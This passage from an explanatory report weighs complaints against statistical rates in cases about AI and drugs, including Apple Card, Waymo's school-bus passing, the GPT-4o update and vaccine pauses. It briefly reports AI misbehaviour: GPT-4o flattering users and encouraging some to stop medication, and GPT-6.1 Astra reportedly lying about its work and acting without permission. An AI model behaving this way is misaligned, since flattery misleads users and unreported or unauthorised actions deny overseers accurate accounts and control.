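The data covered the right period, from the card's launch in August 2019 to the first complaints, but a slightly different population. New York isn't a community property state, so the entrepreneur and his wife were probably not among the applicants analyzed. This difference matters only if the bank treated applicants in other states differently.

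Most of the conflict arises because the couples and the regulator made different comparisons. Spouses who compared offers shared the same household wealth but had different credit files, while the regulator compared unrelated people with similar credit files. In some of the couples who complained, only one spouse was named on the mortgage, or one had several cards and a line of credit while the other had a single card. A bank that looks mainly at individual credit files could therefore offer them very different limits without considering sex.

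Many complainants believed that spouses who share their finances are entitled to the same terms. The regulator calls this a common misconception. The complainants correctly reported that their limits differed, but they were mistaken about the rule that produced the difference.

The complaints also couldn't show how often women did worse than men, because some applicants were more likely to complain than others. Almost everyone who wrote to the regulator after the tweets had been surprised, because earlier applications had led them to expect better terms. People used to being refused had less reason to be surprised. Couples could also compare offers more easily than single applicants could, and a husband with the lower limit would have had little reason to join a public argument about bias against women.

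A small sample is an unlikely explanation. If half of the 400,000 applicants were women and the bank approved about half of each sex, a simple comparison would have a margin of error of only 0.3 percentage points. The regression's margin would be somewhat wider, and the analysis could still have missed a problem confined to a small group. The harder question is how small a gap has to be to count as "similar". The regulator didn't publish the size of the gap or the factors it held fixed. It also didn't specify whether the analysis covered credit limits, which started the dispute, as well as approvals.

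#### Faults that the complaints revealed

The complaints did uncover real problems with how the bank explained credit limits and handled appeals, though most people were looking for a different problem. A customer service agent couldn't explain to the entrepreneur why the two limits differed. US law requires lenders to explain a refusal but not the size of a credit limit, so the bank had no legal duty to tell his wife why hers was low. New cardholders also had to wait six months to appeal, a rule the bank dropped within days of the tweets.

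The regulator concluded that the bank had seemed unprepared for a complex model to surprise people, and that internal deadlines had made things worse. The card also didn't allow authorised users, who can use a card with the account holder's permission and no credit check. Each spouse had to apply separately, so many couples had two limits to compare.

Apple later explained on its website what data the bank used, and in June 2020 the companies started a programme to help rejected applicants qualify. More than 70,000 people had joined by the time of the report, and nearly 5,000 had been approved. None of these faults would have appeared in a regression of credit decisions on sex, because they affected men and women alike.

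#### Whether credit history hides earlier discrimination

One could object that the regulator's adjustments concealed the problem. Suppose a lender offers a $10,000 limit to anyone with a long credit history and a $3,000 limit to anyone with a short one. If 60% of men and 40% of women have long histories, men's limits average $7,200 and women's $5,800. A regression that holds credit history fixed will show no difference between men and women, although women's limits are $1,400 lower on average. If women's histories are shorter because banks used to lend to their husbands, the lender is passing on the effects of old discrimination.

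The regulator accepted much of this. It wrote that income, assets and credit history often reflect the country's history of racial and gender discrimination, so a score based only on these factors can still perpetuate that discrimination. As an example, it said that payday lenders often don't report borrowers who repay, while unpaid loans frequently appear on credit reports. Models that lenders build from past lending data can inherit the same bias.

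The published finding therefore shows that the bank treated similar files similarly, which is a narrower claim than "Apple Card was fair to women". To judge how much credit women lost because of what was in their files, readers would also need the unadjusted gap, which the regulator didn't publish. Its absence makes the finding on disparate impact harder to assess, because the regulator defined disparate impact as unequal outcomes from a neutral policy.

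Repayment records would help test the objection. If women with short credit histories default half as often as men with equally short ones, the histories understate the women's reliability, and the bank is penalising them for a risk they don't pose. This could happen if the women have been helping to pay a mortgage in a husband's name. The card was three months old when the complaints began, but by March 2021 the bank had more than a year of repayments to examine.

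Even equal default rates wouldn't fully resolve the objection. If past discrimination left women with lower pay and smaller savings, some may be less able to repay a large debt. The bank's predictions would then be accurate but still perpetuate the disadvantage. We can't use a regression to decide whether a lender should correct for that, because it is a question about responsibility.

### Waymo's crash rates and the school buses

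Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, has some of the best safety statistics of any AI system in public use. Cameras have also repeatedly recorded its cars passing stopped school buses, which is illegal in every state because children may be crossing the road.

#### What the crash figures cover

Waymo publishes its own comparison with human drivers, which covered 271.3 million driverless miles by June 2026. Its crash counts come from the reports it must file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator. The human crash rates come from police records in the same areas. Waymo raises the human injury rate to account for the 32% of injury crashes that people don't report to the police, and gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most.

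The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded research body, reached a similar result by another method. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read descriptions of 736 crashes of driverless and supervised self-driving vehicles from several companies. They judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police if the vehicle hadn't had expensive sensors and a well-known brand. They found that only 22% would have been reported, including doubtful cases. Waymo's driverless cars accounted for 64 of those crashes, in about 50 million miles from 2021 to 2024.

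| Source | Crashes counted | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Waymo | Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |
| Waymo | Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |
| Teoh and colleagues | Worth reporting to the police | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% lower |
| Teoh and colleagues | Any injury, if worth reporting | 0.28 | 1.49 | 81% lower |

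The two sources agree almost exactly on the percentage for injury crashes, even though both of Waymo's rates are about two and a half times the corresponding IIHS rates. Waymo counts injuries in crashes that the IIHS researchers would have excluded as too minor, and it adjusts the human rate upwards, which the IIHS researchers don't do. These choices roughly cancel out. The agreement between such different methods is reassuring, although both depend on Waymo's own count of its miles.

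Teoh and colleagues describe several other limits. Deciding what a reasonable person would report is subjective. Almost half of the 64 Waymos were empty, so fewer people were inside to be hurt. In Austin, Waymo's crash rate was 3% higher than the human rate, but based on two crashes. The human average also includes drunk and distracted drivers, so a car that beats it isn't necessarily safe.

Nobody died in any of the 64 crashes, but this is weak evidence of a lower fatal crash rate than that of human drivers. At the human rate in the study, 50 million miles would produce about 1.1 involvements in fatal crashes, with about a one in three chance of none.

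#### From one video to a recall

On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta stopped for a school bus, then drove around it as children were getting off. NHTSA opened an inquiry on 17 October because of a media report, and its opening document, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), lists only that incident. Investigators still judged that there had probably been others, partly because Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week.

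The school district in Austin has had cameras on all its buses since 2016, according to NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show*. After the Atlanta case, the district reviewed its footage and found that Waymos had been illegally passing its buses too. No bus driver had reported this to the district's police, an assistant chief said in Fox 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*. In one case, a Waymo drove on while a student was still in the road.

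The district had counted 19 violations by 20 November. Quartz's *Waymo has a school bus problem* reports that five of them came after Waymo told the district, in a letter of 5 November, that software updates were in place. The district asked Waymo to stop driving while students were travelling to and from school, and Waymo refused.

In December Waymo recalled the software in 3,067 vehicles, all of which it had already updated. According to its filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a software release dated 20 August changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. The cars are programmed not to block buses and other priority vehicles, and after the change some that had stopped for a school bus drove on because the software wrongly determined that they were in the bus's way. Waymo installed the update between 5 and 17 November, so some of the five later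 violations may have involved cars that didn't have it yet.

Phil Koopman, an engineer who has worked on autonomous vehicle safety for about 30 years, doubts that this explains everything. In *The Waymo School Bus Problem*, he points out that in many of the videos the car never visibly stopped or even slowed. By mid-January 2026 the Austin count had reached 24.

#### Why the crash rate did not reveal the fault

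The IIHS data ended in December 2024, eight months before the faulty release, so they don't cover the new software. Waymo's figures include that release but combine it with every other one since driverless service began. Koopman argued in early 2026 that most of the company's miles came from different software and were a poor guide to the current version.

That objection has weakened as Waymo's cars have driven more miles. Waymo's totals through June 2026 exceed its totals through December 2025 by about 61 injury crashes and roughly 100 million miles, or 0.6 crashes per million miles. A few of those miles are older ones from Atlanta that the earlier totals left out. Cars running the newer software were therefore involved in no more injury crashes per mile than before, though some of them were still passing school buses.

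The reports and the statistics can both be true because Waymo's comparison counts only crashes in which something touches one of its cars. When a Waymo hit a child near a school in Santa Monica in January 2026, causing minor injuries, the crash belonged in the figures. If a Waymo drives past a bus and narrowly misses a child, the figures include only its mileage. Other violations that involve no contact are also left out. Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles in November because cars had entered closed freeway lanes and failed to stay stopped for police hand signals. The published comparison also excludes freeways.

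Even a collision at a school bus would barely have changed Waymo's injury crash rate. Waymo had about 183 injury crashes in 271.3 million miles, and one more would have raised the rate from 0.675 to 0.678 per million miles.

Waymo has answered questions about school buses with crash statistics. In a statement quoted by Koopman, the company said its cars had "12x fewer crashes involving injuries to pedestrians" than human drivers. That is close to its published figures, but it is an average and doesn't show how the cars behave around school buses. Koopman wants a robotaxi to behave at least as safely as a careful and competent driver *in each specific situation*. By that standard, a good average can't excuse a repeated failure at school buses. Waymo itself says on its website that the crash comparison isn't meant to establish what level of safety is acceptable, which the company assesses separately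 before it releases software.

#### Comparing Waymos with human drivers at school buses

More relevantly, Education Week (2026) quotes Waymo's safety chief as saying that its cars "safely navigate thousands of school bus encounters weekly", that none of the Austin violations caused a collision, and that Waymo was confident of outperforming human drivers around school buses.

The absence of collisions in 24 recorded violations is weak evidence of low risk, because the chance of a collision per violation could still be as high as 12% at 95% confidence. The true risk is surely far lower, but 24 cases are too few to tell how much lower.

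Critics have compared violations per vehicle, but a robotaxi may drive all day while most private cars sit parked. School Transportation News' *intersection of autonomous vehicles and school buses* gives one violation for every 263 ordinary vehicles and one for every four Waymos, a 65-fold difference. Koopman divides Austin's 24 violations by a fleet of 200 to get 12%, against roughly 1% for human drivers. If a Waymo meets ten times as many stopped buses as a private car, the 65-fold difference shrinks to 6.5-fold and Koopman's 12-fold difference almost disappears.

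Koopman also compares Waymo's cars with human drivers, who learn from a violation. Austin had issued more than 7,000 violations to vehicles of all kinds, and about 98% of the people who received one in the first semester didn't receive a second. Waymo's cars kept committing violations after the company had twice said it had fixed the problem. The comparison is a little unfair to Waymo, since a fleet meets far more buses than any one driver and so has more chances to repeat a violation. But the cars share their software, so one known fault can recur across the whole fleet until the company corrects it.

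The cameras are a fairer source than complaints because they record human drivers and Waymos in the same way, but they can't be used to compare cities. Claims Journal's reprint of a Reuters report, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), gives 19 violations in Austin and six in Atlanta. A city without cameras on its buses might record none, no matter how its Waymos behaved.

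#### Whether the software fix worked

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is investigating the Austin incidents. Its preliminary account of one, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), suggests that the cause was not simply a software fault. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo was the first vehicle to stop for a bus that was picking up students. The car prompted a remote human assistant in Michigan to say whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove on. Five other vehicles passed the same bus.

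The car had stopped correctly for the school bus, but a human assistant gave it the wrong answer. Someone watching the video would reasonably conclude instead that the software had failed to recognise the bus. Because the software accepted the wrong answer while the bus's stop arms were out, Waymo may need to change both the software and the way its assistants work. An update that only corrected the mistaken belief about blocking the bus would not have prevented this violation.

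On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a "recall query" into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to find out whether the fix was adequate. The agency said that most of the incidents it had identified happened after 17 November 2025, when Waymo had finished installing the update. This is good evidence that the fix didn't end the violations, whatever their cause, but the fix may still have helped.

The faulty release was in wide use for about nine weeks before Waymo finished the update, while NHTSA's earlier inquiry stayed open for almost a year afterwards. If there were ten incidents a week for nine school weeks, then three a week for the next 36, there would be 90 before the fix and 108 after it. Most incidents would follow the fix even though the weekly number had fallen by 70%. Waymo's weekly mileage also grew substantially over the period, which would have increased the number of buses its cars encountered.

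Waymo says it has greatly improved its cars' behaviour and has received no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026). A citation requires a camera or a police officer, and schools close for much of the summer, so there may have been fewer violations or just fewer chances to record them.

The most useful number would be violations per encounter with a stopped school bus, calculated separately for each software version and for human drivers in the same places. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA asked Waymo for much of the data this calculation would require, including how often each car had encountered a stopped school bus and which software version it was running at the time of each incident. The agency marked the total number of incidents as confidential in the filing that opened the recall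 query.

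## Deciding whether reports or rates should govern action

Operators and regulators usually have to decide what to do before they know whether the reports or the statistics are right. More people may be hurt while they wait for a reliable rate, but if they act on every alarming report, they will repeatedly withdraw useful products over faults that don't exist.

A few reports can justify action when the harm is severe or permanent, because later findings can't undo it. The case is stronger if the reports show how the system caused the harm, as when a log shows it recommending a lethal dose. Fast-growing use is a reason to act sooner, since more people will be exposed each month. Action is also easier to justify when the operator can easily reverse it. Restoring last week's version of a chatbot, for example, may take only a day.

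Rates should govern action when the reported event would be common without the AI system. Among 10 million users, thousands will have a panic attack in any week whatever software they use, so a hundred reports of panic attacks after a conversation mean little without the usual rate for comparison. Rates are also necessary when preventing one harm causes another. A stricter filter on medical questions will block some dangerous answers and some that people needed, but someone who got no answer has nothing dramatic to report. A claim that a system treats one group worse is also a claim about rates. Before withdrawing a product that many people depend on, an operator has to know how much good it does, which complaints almost never show.

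### A threshold for acting

Suppose users report that a chatbot's new version gives dangerous medical advice, and an investigation will take four weeks. If the fault is real, it will cause 20 severe injuries in that time. Rolling back to the old version would prevent them, but users would lose some improvements, and the operator judges that loss to be as bad as half a severe injury. The operator should roll back if

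> chance that the fault is real × injuries prevented > cost of rolling back

The break-even chance is 0.5 ÷ 20, or 2.5%. An operator should therefore roll back if it thinks there is more than a 2.5% chance that the reports are right, even if it thinks they are probably wrong. The threshold varies a lot with the circumstances.

| What changes | Injuries prevented | Cost, in injuries | Roll back if the chance exceeds |
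| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 20 | 0.5 | 2.5% |
| The investigation takes one week | 5 | 0.5 | 10% |
| Use doubles every week | 75 | 0.5 | 0.7% |
| The old version has half the fault | 10 | 0.5 | 5% |
| Many patients rely on the new version | 20 | 8 | 40% |
| The new version prevents more injuries than the fault causes | 20 | 25 | Never |

The operator must also estimate the chance that the fault is real. Suppose 1% of past updates had a fault this serious, and three matching reports are ten times as likely to arrive if the fault exists as if it doesn't. The reports then raise the odds of a fault from 1:99 to 10:99, or a chance of about 9%. This is well above 2.5%, although the reports are still probably wrong.

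This calculation compares rolling back at once with leaving the new version running for four weeks. A quick test may be better than either. If staff could determine in one day whether there was a fault, a real fault would cause about 0.7 injuries before they knew, and the rollback would then add another 0.5. If there were no fault, testing would add almost none. Testing first is therefore better than an immediate rollback unless the chance of a fault exceeds 0.5 ÷ 1.21, or about 41%. Few tests are that decisive, especially for faults that appear only in long conversations, and an operator that needs weeks to test should roll back in the meantime.

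#### Objections to the calculation

The operator chooses the inputs, so it can get the answer it wants by assuming a low chance of a fault or a high rollback cost. Trying a range of values reduces this problem. If the plausible chance of a fault runs from 5% to 30% and the threshold is 2.5%, every value in the range leads to the same decision. If the range falls on both sides of the threshold, the calculation doesn't settle the decision. Recording the rollback cost before any complaints arrive makes that figure harder to adjust later.

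A low threshold also produces many false alarms. If an operator rolled back 100 times on a 5% chance each time, about 95 rollbacks would be unnecessary. They would still be worthwhile as a policy, because the 100 rollbacks together do as much harm as 50 injuries and prevent 100. But the harm may grow faster than the number of rollbacks, because users who lose features every few days may leave for a more dangerous product, and staff may stop taking alarms seriously.

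Some critics object to weighing a rollback's mild inconvenience to millions of people against an injury that can ruin one person's life, because the injured person never agreed to the trade. The precautionary principle goes further and requires whoever runs a risky activity to prove it safe, even before science has fully established the danger. Other critics say precaution ignores the people who lose out during the delay. City Journal's *Safety Cannot Be the Only Goal* accepts that delaying an irreversible decision can be valuable if better information is coming, but argues that forgone benefits can be irreversible too. This objection is weak for a chatbot update that mostly changes its tone, but much stronger for a vaccine in a pandemic.

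### Pausing, warning, fixing and withdrawing

The evidence an operator needs depends on what it plans to do. Drug regulators have many options short of a ban. *Delays in the post-marketing withdrawal of drugs* (Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson, 2015) describes several, including adding a side effect to the label, listing patients who shouldn't take the drug, writing to doctors and requiring changes to a safety study. Regulators can combine these steps, and they don't always choose the same ones. After deaths from liver damage, the diabetes drug troglitazone was withdrawn from the British market, while the US at first only required closer monitoring of patients' livers.

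For an AI system, four actions cover most cases.

| Action | When it fits | Evidence it needs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pause | The harm is severe and the pause is easy to reverse | A few well-documented cases, and a chance of a real fault above the threshold |
| Warn | People can lower their own risk | Good reason to believe in the harm, and the best available estimate of how common it is |
| Fix | Staff know what causes the fault | A repeatable failure, and tests showing that the change removes it without causing another |
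| Withdraw | No warning or fix would make the product acceptable | Rates of harm and benefit, compared with what people would use instead |

A pause needs a review date, because an indefinite pause is in effect a withdrawal made without enough evidence. A warning needs less proof than the other actions but also achieves less, particularly for people who don't recognise the harm. Fixes can also achieve less than expected, as Waymo's school bus recall did. Withdrawal needs the most evidence because it removes the product's benefits for everyone, though an operator can reasonably accept less evidence if the product does little good or has a safer substitute.

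### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI let good statistics override a vague human warning when it released its April 2025 update to GPT-4o. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One of them added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks to the scores used to train the model. OpenAI later concluded that the changes had together weakened its main training signal, which had been limiting flattery.

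Before the launch, automated tests measured the model's personality and its skill at tasks such as maths and coding. Safety tests could block a release, but they mainly covered malicious users and a few high-stakes topics, such as suicide. Experienced staff also did what the company calls "vibe checks", talking to the model to get a sense of how it behaved, and a small number of users tried the new version in an A/B test. The results generally looked good. The staff who had doubts were more worried about the model's tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy.

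The A/B test was weaker evidence than it seemed because it relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and OpenAI had just trained the model to get more thumbs-ups. A good result showed that the training had worked, not that the answers were good for people. Approval is also an unreliable measure here, since users of Claude gave above-average ratings to conversations that risked distorting their beliefs.

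OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back the update on the testers' unease alone, and it chose to launch. The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and was complete by Friday. Complaints spread online. Dai and colleagues describe posts in which ChatGPT encouraged people to stop taking their medication and endorsed conspiracy theories. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt, which reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

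OpenAI has called the launch the wrong decision, and the threshold supports that view. Postponing an update by a week does little harm, so even a small chance of serious harm would have justified it. However, the testers may deserve less credit than they seem to in hindsight. If experienced staff feel that something is slightly off about most updates, the feeling is weak evidence of a problem, and OpenAI doesn't say in its account how often they had raised similar doubts about updates that turned out fine. The sensible course would have been to ask them what bothered them and spend a few days building a test for it.

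#### Whether OpenAI kept its promise

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and a bad personality as reasons to block a launch. It would act on qualitative signals if necessary, even when A/B tests looked good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and sometimes let volunteers try a model early.

The best public evidence on that promise is OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, about a month before its planned release. *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety* (Pearl, 2026), a Gizmodo article, cites a Wall Street Journal report that the model wasn't always honest about what it had done and went ahead with tasks without asking permission. OpenAI gave up a lot by cancelling it, since people had expected a major improvement, especially on tasks the model handles without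 human help, according to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026).

In early 2025 OpenAI used its tests for deception mostly to track progress, but in 2026 deception helped to stop a release. Kanchwala (2026) reported in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* that the new model did worse than its predecessor in two evaluations, so OpenAI did not have to trust testers' impressions over statistics. OpenAI therefore appears to have kept the part of its promise about blocking launches for bad behaviour. It is still unknown whether it would hold back a model that does well on every metric but that a few testers dislike. Outsiders might never hear about such a decision, since a company has little reason to announce that it delayed a model.

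### The pause of the Johnson & Johnson vaccine

US health agencies faced a harder version of this decision in 2021. On 13 April, the CDC and the FDA recommended pausing Johnson & Johnson's one-dose Covid-19 vaccine after six reports of a rare condition that combines clots in the veins draining the brain with a low level of platelets, the blood cells that help clots form. The six patients were women aged 18 to 48, and one had died, according to Boston University's *Pausing J&J Vaccine Rollout Is a Move to Keep Public Trust*. Americans had received nearly 7 million doses by then (The Washington Times, 2021), so the agencies acted on less than one reported case per million doses.

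This combination was so unusual that six cases stood out, as six reports of headaches would not have. Doctors in Europe had recently described similar cases after AstraZeneca's vaccine, which works in a similar way, and nobody had reported any after the other two vaccines in use in the US. The alert could also protect patients who were already ill, because doctors often treat clots with heparin, which they should avoid in this condition.

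The agencies had good reason to fear more cases. Symptoms began 6 to 15 days after vaccination, and many people had been vaccinated too recently to have fallen ill. By 21 April reviewers had confirmed 15 cases in 7.98 million doses, and three of those patients had died. *Updated Recommendations from the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices* (MacNeil, Su and colleagues, 2021) gives a reported rate of 7.0 per million doses for women aged 18 to 49 and 0.9 for older women. There were no reports among men.

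Government scientists then estimated what a million doses would do over one month, compared with no vaccination.

| Group | Covid-19 hospital admissions prevented | Covid-19 deaths prevented | Clotting cases expected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Women 18–49 | 297 | 6 | 7 |
| Women 50 and over | 2,454 | 394 | 1 |
| Men 18–49 | 272 | 6 | 1 |
| Men 50 and over | 2,821 | 471 | 0 |

The benefits far outweighed the risk for older people, but the margin was much smaller for younger women. If a fifth of clotting patients died, as in the 15 known cases, seven cases would mean one or two deaths, compared with six deaths prevented. The table also leaves out the option of another vaccine. A young woman who could get one the same week would gain similar protection without this risk.

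On 23 April an expert committee voted 10 to 4 to resume vaccinating all adults, with a warning. Those who voted against wanted a stronger warning about the risk to younger women. Limiting the vaccine to people over 50 would have avoided 24 of the 26 clotting cases expected over six months. But the models predicted that it would prevent only 54 to 257 Covid-19 deaths, compared with 586 to 1,435 if all adults were eligible.

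#### What the pause cost

The same models allow a rough estimate of how many deaths the pause might have caused. They are based on 9.8 million doses over six months at half the earlier pace, so ten days at full pace comes to about 1.1 million doses. At the modelled benefit per dose, these would have prevented roughly 60 to 160 deaths and caused about three clotting cases. This estimate assumes that no missed dose was replaced. Most people could wait ten days or get another vaccine, so the real number of deaths was probably much lower. Still, Pink Sheet's *With J&J's COVID Vaccine Pause Now Lifted* quotes a committee member who found the potential loss "striking".

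People with the fewest alternatives also had the most to lose from the pause. Before the pause, 68% of the local vaccination programmes the CDC surveyed were directing this vaccine to homeless people and 64% to people who couldn't leave home, because it needed only one visit.

Researchers disagree about whether the pause put people off vaccination in general. It clearly damaged this vaccine's reputation, since the share of Americans willing to take it fell from 49% to 19%. CNN (2021) reported a poll in which about one in five unvaccinated adults said the pause had changed their mind about getting a Covid-19 vaccine. *Modeling Vaccination as a Diffusion Process* uses an economic model to estimate that 11 million fewer Americans had received a vaccine by mid-June because of the pause, which could have led to as many as 500 extra deaths.

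The surveys that followed opinion over time suggest the opposite. *Impact of vaccine pause due to Thrombosis with thrombocytopenia syndrome (TTS)* (Salmon, Schuh and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 56,193 unvaccinated people about their intentions before, during and after the pause. The hesitant share rose by 0.7 percentage points a day before the pause and 0.4 a day during it, then levelled off. Part of any such rise is automatic, because willing people get vaccinated and leave the group. The COVID States Project's *Update on the Johnson & Johnson vaccine pause* also found no effect on intentions, and attributed the slowdown in vaccinations to a shortage of people who still wanted to be vaccinated.

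That shortage is a serious problem for the estimate of 11 million. Vaccinations of all brands slowed at about the time of the pause, and a model that overestimates how many willing people remained will count the shortfall as an effect of the pause. The surveys also have a weakness, since fewer than 7% of the people invited to Salmon's took part. On balance, the pause seems more likely to have had a small effect on overall vaccination than a large one.

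The pause looks harder to justify now than it did on 13 April, when the true risk might have been many times higher. It could have been communicated better. In a survey summarised by the Alliance for Pandemic Preparedness, 557 unvaccinated adults read official material mentioning "a small number of reports", and 58% guessed that the number was 100 or more. A warning should give the actual count and the exposure, such as six cases in 7 million doses, and it has to reach people. Of the 30 people in Salmon's survey who received the vaccine after the pause, 22% said nobody had told them about the clotting risk.

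### Drugs withdrawn on case reports

Regulators have often gone much further than a pause, withdrawing medicinal products on the strength of case reports. In *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions*, Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson (2016) looked for the best evidence that existed before each product's first withdrawal. For 330 products (71%), it was case reports or similarly weak evidence. Only 33 withdrawals were supported by a randomised trial or a systematic review. The earlier study, of 95 drugs withdrawn because of deaths, found that 83% of the withdrawals were based on case reports.

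This reliance on case reports has declined. Among drugs that were later withdrawn, case reports were the best evidence for withdrawing 85% of those launched in the 1950s and 35% of those launched from 2000 to 2008, although the later group contained only 26 drugs.

Decisions to withdraw drugs were slow, even though they relied on weak evidence. The median time from the first report of a reaction to the first withdrawal was six years, or three for drugs launched after 1960. Even after a reported death, 47% of the drugs launched after 1950 stayed on sale everywhere for more than two years. Countries also reached different conclusions, and 179 of the 462 products were withdrawn in only one country. Sweden withdrew the painkiller metamizole in 1974, brought it back in 1995 and withdrew it again in 1999.

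Onakpoya and colleagues argue that some deaths were avoidable and that regulators should consider suspending drugs earlier. The delays are a reason to investigate faster. But the studies include only withdrawn drugs, and thousands of others attract alarming reports and turn out to be acceptable. We can't judge whether acting on case reports is a good policy without knowing how many of those acceptable drugs it would have removed. Some of the withdrawals are also still disputed because nobody established the cause.

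For AI operators, the history mostly supports using reports to justify temporary measures. Regulators hesitate to revoke a drug company's licence because the company may never get it back. A chatbot operator can switch off a feature and restore it within days, so it has much less excuse for waiting years to act.

### Agreeing on triggers in advance

OpenAI had to weigh its testers' doubts when the update was ready to launch, which is a bad time to decide how much doubts should count. Dai and colleagues propose a system called aggregated individual reporting that would settle such questions earlier. Anyone affected by a particular AI system could report a bad experience. Whoever runs the reporting system would combine the reports as they arrived and take certain actions if the reports showed a pattern described beforehand.

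The actions available depend on who runs the scheme, which could be the operator, a customer such as a hospital, or an outside body such as a charity. Dai and colleagues imagine that reports of widespread dangerous behaviour by ChatGPT would lead OpenAI to restore the previous model and examine why its tests had failed. A hospital could tell doctors when not to trust an AI scribe. A charity that found a pattern of unfair loan refusals could gather evidence for a lawsuit.

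The proposal lets whoever sets up the scheme choose the numbers. For example, an operator might decide that if five users in one week submit logs in which the chatbot tells them to stop taking prescribed medication, staff must begin replaying those conversations within a day. If the failure rate across the replays exceeds 1%, staff must restore the previous version.

Pooled reports can bring about changes that separate complaints don't. The FairFare project collected pay data from ride-hailing drivers to find out what they really earned. According to Dai and colleagues, its statistics helped drivers organise and directly influenced legislation. Each driver might already have suspected that pay was low, but a company can dismiss one driver's account as an exception.

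#### Objections to the proposal

Reporting schemes attract manipulation. Online crowds already "review-bomb" businesses they dislike, and a rival could send hundreds of false reports to force a rollback. Requiring a log with each report defeats simple fakes, because the operator can check it against its own records. An outside body doesn't have those records, so the operator is best able to detect false reports, but it also has the strongest motive to ignore true ones.

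A fixed trigger also favours groups that complain readily. If one in five harmed people reports, five reports will arrive after about 25 harms, but if one in 100 reports, it will take about 500. Regular random audits and lower triggers for groups that report less would help. Without these, a scheme meant to give everyone a voice could mostly protect the groups most likely to report.

Reporting schemes also cost money because somebody has to read the reports, and charities often fund independent schemes for only a few years. UberCheats, a browser extension that gig workers used to check their pay, no longer exists. An operator can afford its own scheme but may keep the findings secret. When the Mozilla Foundation published its study of regretted YouTube recommendations, YouTube responded publicly but never said whether it had changed anything as a result.

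Triggers also miss harms that nobody has imagined. Dai and colleagues allow for schemes that look for emerging themes instead, but then a person must judge whether a theme is serious enough to act on, which loses part of the advantage of deciding in advance. They regard all these problems as reasons to design schemes carefully rather than to avoid them. That seems right for triggers that lead to a quick check or a short pause, where a false alarm does little harm, but withdrawing a product automatically based on a count of reports would be reckless.

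### Checking whether a fix worked

Publicity can make complaint counts misleading in either direction when an operator uses them to judge a fix. Suppose a chatbot receives 60 true reports of dangerous dosage advice a week. A newspaper covers the problem, which makes harmed users four times as likely to report, and the operator then halves the rate of bad advice. Reports double to 120 a week, even though the fix worked. If the operator had done nothing, reports would have risen to 240 a week and then dropped back to 60 as the story faded, and that drop would have looked like an improvement in the chatbot.

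One remedy is to compare the reports with complaints about a problem that the fix shouldn't affect. If reports of invented legal cases rose fourfold, from 50 to 200, publicity probably explains that rise. Dosage reports only doubled, so the dosage problem has roughly halved. The method fails if the story affected the two kinds of report differently. A story about drug doses will probably prompt more reports about doses than about legal cases, which would make the fix look less effective than it was.

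A randomised release avoids this difficulty. For one week, the operator gives the fixed version to a random half of users without telling anyone which version they have. Both halves see the same news. If 90 reports come from the old version and 45 from the new one, the fix has cut reports by half, with a 95% confidence interval of about 28% to 65%. Because this method leaves half the users exposed to a known fault, it is acceptable when the fault is a wrong train time but not when it is a lethal dose.

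For severe harms, the operator can replay the original conversations on both versions, along with new ones on the same subject to test whether the fix works beyond the published examples. It should also compare random samples of real conversations from before and after the fix. The same people should grade both samples, in mixed order and by the same definition. The results of these checks don't depend on who complains. The graders should also look for new problems, such as a chatbot that now refuses to discuss doses.

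Small informal tests can't show that a fault has gone. In September 2026, TechRadar's *'ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless'* reported that some users found ChatGPT as sycophantic as ever, while the writer's five tests suggested it had improved. Even if ChatGPT had passed all five, it could still have been flattering people in up to 45% of similar conversations, at 95% confidence. The users' complaints don't settle the matter either, because people who have read about sycophancy are quicker to notice it.

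The most convincing check uses outcomes that are recorded whether or not anyone complains. Asthma deaths in New Zealand fell markedly after the asthma drug fenoterol left the market, according to Onakpoya and colleagues' study of drug deaths. Death records don't depend on patients' willingness to report side effects, though other changes in asthma care could have contributed to the fall. A pharmacy that fixes its chatbot could count the dosing errors that pharmacists catch at the counter, provided they check every prescription as carefully as they did before the story was published.

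## What regulators and courts require of each kind of evidence

Most laws that require companies to report harm from AI apply after a single event and don't require data on how much people used the system. But discrimination cases against a whole system usually depend on a comparison between groups, so a person who believes a system treated them unfairly also needs statistics.

### What starts each duty

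| Rule | Who acts | What triggers it | Deadline | Exposure data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Provider of a high-risk AI system | A serious incident that the system caused or probably caused | 15 days, or 10 for a death and 2 for a widespread infringement or a breakdown of critical infrastructure | Not required |
| EU AI Act, Article 85 | Anyone | Grounds to think somebody has broken the Act | None | Not required |
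| California's SB 53 | Developer of a very large AI model | A "critical safety incident" | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Not required |
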